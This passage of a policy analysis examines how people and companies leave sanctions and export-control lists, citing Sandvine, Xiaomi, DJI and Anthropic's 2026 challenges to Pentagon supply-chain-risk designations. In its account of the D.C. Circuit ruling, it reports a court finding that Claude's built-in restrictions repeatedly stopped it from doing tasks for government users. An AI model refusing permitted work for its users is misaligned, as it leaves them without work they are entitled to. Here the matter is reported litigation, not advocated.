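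The UN has delisted some people for changing their conduct. The warlord Gulbuddin Hekmatyar signed a peace agreement with the Afghan government in September 2016. In return, the government promised to argue for his removal, and the UN delisted him in February 2017. The UN has delisted others after a change of power. Ahmed al-Sharaa led the Syrian armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew the government in December 2024, and then became president. The Security Council delisted him in November 2025, and its sanctions committee removed the group in February 2026 (Security Council Report, 2026). Sharaa was delisted less than a year after the overthrow, a much shorter wait than usual.

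Removal from the UN list doesn't always end the sanctions. The United States kept at least 103 people and organisations under its own sanctions after the UN had removed them, including 94 of the 251 removed from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. American measures can keep someone out of much of the world's banking system, so UN removal may have changed very little for these targets. Removal can also be temporary. The UN restored 121 Iranian names in September 2025, as many as it had ever listed, so the 37 it had removed are apparently back.

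### Leaving the Entity List

A company that wants to leave the Entity List writes to the committee of agencies that put it there and explains why it no longer belongs. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so one agency can keep the company on the list, much as one government can at the UN. The company has no right to a hearing and can't appeal to anyone else in the Commerce Department.

The process can work quickly when a company can fix what the agencies object to. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects internet traffic, in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for surveillance and censorship. Sandvine changed its leadership, left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more. BIS removed it from the list eight months after adding it. It helped that Sandvine could give up its undemocratic customers and still have a business.

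Challenging a listing in court is harder, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges overturn unreasonable agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that BIS listed over alleged forced labour, made the second argument and lost in 2022. The Chinese AI companies on the list seem to have only protested publicly. Zhipu, for example, said in January 2025 that its listing had no factual basis.

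### Companies in court

Companies have had more success against the US defence department, whose lists don't all have this protection from the courts.

| Case | Date of listing | Date of ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changji Esquel (Entity List) | July 2020 | July 2022 | Lost on appeal |
| Xiaomi (Chinese military companies) | January 2021 | March 2021 | Won a temporary order |
| DJI (Chinese military companies) | October 2022 | September 2025 | Lost |
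| Anthropic, California | March 2026 | August 2026 | Won |
| Anthropic, Washington | March 2026 | September 2026 | Lost, 2–1 |

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, faced a ban on American investment after the US defence department listed it. The department based the listing mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. A judge found this evidence far too weak, since a great many consumer technology companies invest in 5G and AI. In May 2021 the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

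DJI, the drone maker, sued over a later version of the same list. The judge rejected several of the department's claims, including that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company. He still upheld the listing, because DJI had official recognition from a Chinese government programme and its drones have military uses. As in Kadi's case, one good reason was enough to justify a listing. The judge also deferred to the department on national security. Given that deference, and because most leading AI developers make something with military uses, they should expect a result closer to DJI's than to Xiaomi's.

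Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI developer challenging a listing. The defence department wanted to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. The designations restricted who could use Anthropic's products in defence work but didn't deny the company chips.

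California judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation that same month, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, and struck it down in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The department had kept seeking work with the company, which made little sense if it feared sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

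The second case had the opposite outcome in September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges accepted that the department had a real security concern. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The majority held that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its political views.

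The law normally requires the department to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. In an urgent case the department can act first and hear the supplier soon afterwards, which is close to the EU's rule for first listings. The majority thought the department had treated Anthropic fairly. Anthropic might have lost in an EU court too, because the court would have wanted evidence for at least one of the department's reasons for the exclusion, and the department had some.

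A defence official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk despite a judge's ruling (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Anthropic had been designated under two laws, and a company in that position has to defeat both designations to be free of their effects. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

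### Appeals while hardware ages

A slow appeal might clear an AI company's name, but it wouldn't undo much of the harm. When a government lifts an asset freeze, the target gets the money back, sometimes with interest, but a company that wins its appeal after three years can't recover the lost years of training, and the chips it wanted are out of date. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release 22 major models in the eleven years that an average UN removal took, and almost two in the eleven months between DJI filing its lawsuit and losing it.

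Secret evidence may be less of an obstacle for AI listings than it was for terrorism listings. Some evidence will come from informants or intercepted messages, which governments have good reason to protect. But much of the known evidence against Inspur and Nettrix came from company reports, patents and websites. BIS could give a company a summary of such evidence without endangering anyone, and let a judge see the secret evidence.

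The fastest remedy is provisional review, in which a judge or independent panel makes an initial assessment and can suspend a weak listing. Xiaomi obtained an order within two months of being listed, and Anthropic obtained its first order within a month. The appeals court refused in April to pause Anthropic's other designation, but it sped up the case because the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

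For chips, though, suspending a listing can do permanent harm too. A company could use a two-month pause to buy chips that it would keep for years, even if it lost. A panel could avoid this by letting the company rent compute during the review but not take delivery of chips. If the company lost, the cloud provider could end its access. The company would still keep any models it had trained in the meantime, so the panel would also have to limit how much compute the company could rent.

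Expiry dates would help companies whose listings are outdated. The EU court's ruling on Kadi's 1992 hiring decision shows that evidence that might justify a listing at first can be too old a few years later. If Entity List entries lapsed after two years unless a majority of agencies renewed them, a company facing four agencies would need to persuade two of them instead of all four. Reviewing all 3,200 entries every two years would mean about 30 a week, so BIS would probably have to limit expiry dates to chip and AI entries. Renewal should require only a majority, because EU renewals must be unanimous and Hungary got several Russians removed in March 2025 by threatening to block a renewal.

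A company can learn what to change from published removal conditions, but not from expiry dates or quick reviews. Sandvine's case suggests that a company will make expensive changes if it expects that doing so will get it off the list. BIS could add conditions to each entry, such as ending sales to a named military institute and letting outside auditors check. However, a company may meet the conditions and move the same work to an affiliate. For a chip designer like Biren, whose products are the problem, the only realistic condition would be a limit on who can buy its chips, and American auditors could check that only if the Chinese government let them in.
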